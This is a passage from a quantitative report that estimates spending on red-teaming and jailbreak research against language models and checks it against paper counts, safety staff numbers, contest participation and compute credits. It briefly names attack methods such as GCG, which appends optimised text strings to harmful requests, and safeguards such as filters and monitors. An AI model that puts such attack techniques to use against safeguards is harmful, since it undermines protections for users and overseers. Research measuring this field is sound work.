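Those extremes are unlikely. Suppose each share has a one in six chance of being below half its central value, and the same chance of being above double. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three shares are below half is 1 in 216 (6 × 6 × 6). More often, the errors partly cancel. If they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the spread of the product on that scale grows with the square root of the number of shares. The product then has a one in six chance of being more than a factor of 3.3 (2 to the power √3) below its central value, and the same chance of being more than that factor above it, compared with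 a factor of 8 for the extremes.

Applying that factor to the developers' $618 million, and leaving the other performers at $145 million, gives a range of about $330 million to $2.2 billion (calculated). The total would fall within that range about two times in three. This range is more useful than $115 million to $3.4 billion, but it could still be too narrow because the errors may not be independent. The same person chose all the shares, mostly without direct evidence, and someone who overestimates the importance of attack research at Anthropic may do the same at Google.

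Adding estimates for several organisations usually narrows the range, as it did in McAleese's estimate for four companies. The effect is small here because one group of organisations dominates the sum, and a single company's records support most of that group's figure.

### What published papers suggest

Counting papers provides a check that doesn't depend on the budgets, but it is difficult to choose which papers to count. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a deliberately broad definition and found about 45,000 academic articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* used Anthropic's model to select papers more strictly and found close to 4,000.

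Counts of attack papers also vary. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) searched three groups of conference proceedings in June 2025 and kept 76 papers on red teaming out of 433 candidates. It excluded work that focused on images or computer code.

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a much larger collection, a database of language model security papers kept by the company Promptfoo. They had an AI model extract every attack that people could carry out on a finished model. It found attacks in 863 papers: 45 from 2023, 194 from 2024, 365 from 2025 and 259 from the first months of 2026.

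Even this database misses most of the field. Iyer and colleagues checked it against the reference list of an independent survey and found that it had eight of the 26 papers it should have contained. Correcting for this gap means multiplying the counts by 3.25 (26/8). Because the sample is small, the right multiplier could easily be anywhere from 2 to 6 (calculated).

*LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the weaknesses of language models, allows a second count. One of its groups contains papers about security risks, including both attacks and defences. Multiplying that group's yearly share by the number of papers the survey collected gives about 390 papers in 2023, 1,140 in 2024 and 380 in the first quarter of 2025 (calculated). At Zhang's ratio of 1.24 attack papers to each defence paper, 55% of those would be attack papers.

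The estimate assumes that each paper takes one person-year of work across all its authors. A year of a doctoral student's work costs about $67,000, as in the estimate for British universities. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* reports that MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gives each fellow $12,000 for computing, and the estimate adds the same amount for each paper. The total is $79,000 per paper, or about $80,000.

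| Calculated, except for the first row | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers counted by Iyer and colleagues | 45 | 194 | 365 |
| The same, scaled up for missing papers | 146 | 631 | 1,186 |
| Attack papers based on *LLLMs* | 216 | 631 | 838 |
| Cost of the scaled-up count, $ million | 12 | 50 | 95 |
| Cost of the *LLLMs* count, $ million | 17 | 50 | 67 |
| Central estimate for universities, nonprofits and contractors, $ million | 7 | 14 | 17 |
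| Central estimate for all performers, $ million | 27 | 89 | 225 |

(The *LLLMs* figure for 2025 multiplies the first quarter by four.)

The two counts agree more closely than their methods justify, and the exact match in 2024 is a coincidence. Both costs are lower than the central total in every year, but much higher than the part of that total assigned to universities, nonprofits and contractors.

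That second gap probably reflects an error in the estimate. At $80,000 a paper, $17 million would have paid for 211 papers in 2025, but the Promptfoo database contained 365 from that year even before scaling up. Some came from companies, and some were probably about defences, since a paper that tests a defence against a known attack would also count. But such papers would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. More likely, universities pay for a good deal of attack research out of general funds, especially in China, where the government estimate includes an institute but no universities.

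If universities and nonprofits produced four fifths of the scaled-up papers in 2025, their work would have cost $76 million, and the year's total would rise from $225 million to about $284 million (both calculated). The central estimate doesn't include this correction because it depends on a check of only 26 papers, but the estimate's university figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

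The central estimate of spending rose by a factor of 8 between 2023 and 2025, and so did the number of papers in the Promptfoo database. The *LLLMs* count rose by a factor of about 4. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) found that yearly publications on automated red teaming roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025. The match with the Promptfoo database is only weak support for the estimate, because some of the database's growth may come from better coverage of recent papers. Spending could also rise faster than the number of papers because AI developers' computing bills grew so quickly.

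### Counting researchers instead

The estimate for developers is hard to test against papers, but it can be checked against staff numbers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) compared five large AI developers and put the safety team at less than 5% of staff at each. The central estimate assumes that Anthropic had 200 safety staff in 2025, which would be less than 5% of its staff only if the company had more than 4,000 employees (calculated).

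If Anthropic was smaller than that, the assumption may be too high. But Arb Research leaves out work on misuse, while the figure of 200 includes people who enforce account rules and study deliberate attacks. Both figures could be right if much of Anthropic's safety staff worked on misuse.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also estimates that the equivalent of more than 100 full-time staff work on safeguards that operate while a model is in use, such as filters and monitors. The central estimate for AI developers works out at about $1.8 million per attack researcher in 2025, including computing. At that rate, 100 people working on safeguards would cost $180 million. The middle boundary adds $423 million for defence research that year, more than twice as much (all calculated).

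The comparison is some evidence that the middle figure is too high. But "more than 100" could mean 110 or 250, and the topic excludes work on training models to resist attacks.

### Unpublished work and cheap papers

Most of the gap between the cost of papers and the central total is spending on work inside AI developers. An employee who finds a jailbreak may report it to the team that trains the model and never write a paper. The company has paid for that research, but it doesn't appear in a publication database.

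When companies do publish, a paper can cost far more than $80,000. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 43 authors for Anthropic's first paper on Constitutional Classifiers, its filters against jailbreaks. If each spent one month on it at $600,000 a year, their time cost $2.15 million (calculated), or 27 times the standard figure. The paper is mainly about defence, but a large study of attacks would have similar staff costs.

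Many other papers probably cost much less. Each new model gives researchers another target, and Zhang argues that applying a known technique to a new target can be enough for publication. Iyer and colleagues found 376 papers that mention GCG, under 29 different names. GCG is an automated method from 2023 that finds strings of text to add to a harmful request. Only about 18% of the attacks mentioned in their collection were new in the paper that mentioned them. If half of the papers in 2025 took three months of one person's time and cost $20,000 each, the average cost per paper would fall to $50,000, and the year's total would fall from $95 million to $59 million (calculated).

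The price per paper may be too high for a quick university study and is certainly too low for a large company project, so the two errors partly cancel in the total. Paper counts are therefore better for testing the university figure than the total.

### Unpaid work and free access

Attack contests give an idea of how much unpaid time a spending total can miss, because organisers usually pay only the people who succeed. If the 15,000 or so people around Gray Swan's original contests spent an average of five hours each on attacks, they contributed 75,000 hours. At $50 an hour, that time was worth $3.75 million, more than the $2.4 million the central estimate includes for all bounties and prizes over the whole period (all calculated). The five-hour average is a guess. Many entrants probably try a few prompts and leave, while a few spend weeks on it.

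Unpaid time also affects the comparison with papers. A student may work on a jailbreak paper at weekends, or an engineer may help with one outside office hours. The check above counts such a paper as a full person-year even if half of that time was unpaid.

The narrow count probably misses free model access. If a developer gives a university $12,000 of credit to test its model, the university spends nothing, so its accounts don't show the credit. The developer pays for the computing, but probably records it under the cost of serving customers instead of under safety research.

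The missing amount is probably a few million dollars a year for the whole field. If each of the 1,186 papers in 2025 used $12,000 of computing, the total was $14 million, and if developers gave away a third of that as credits, the gifts came to about $5 million (both calculated). Developers value credits at the price customers pay, so if that price includes a profit, the gifts cost them less. Researchers who run an open model on a university's own machines need no credits from a developer, though the university still pays for the machines and electricity.
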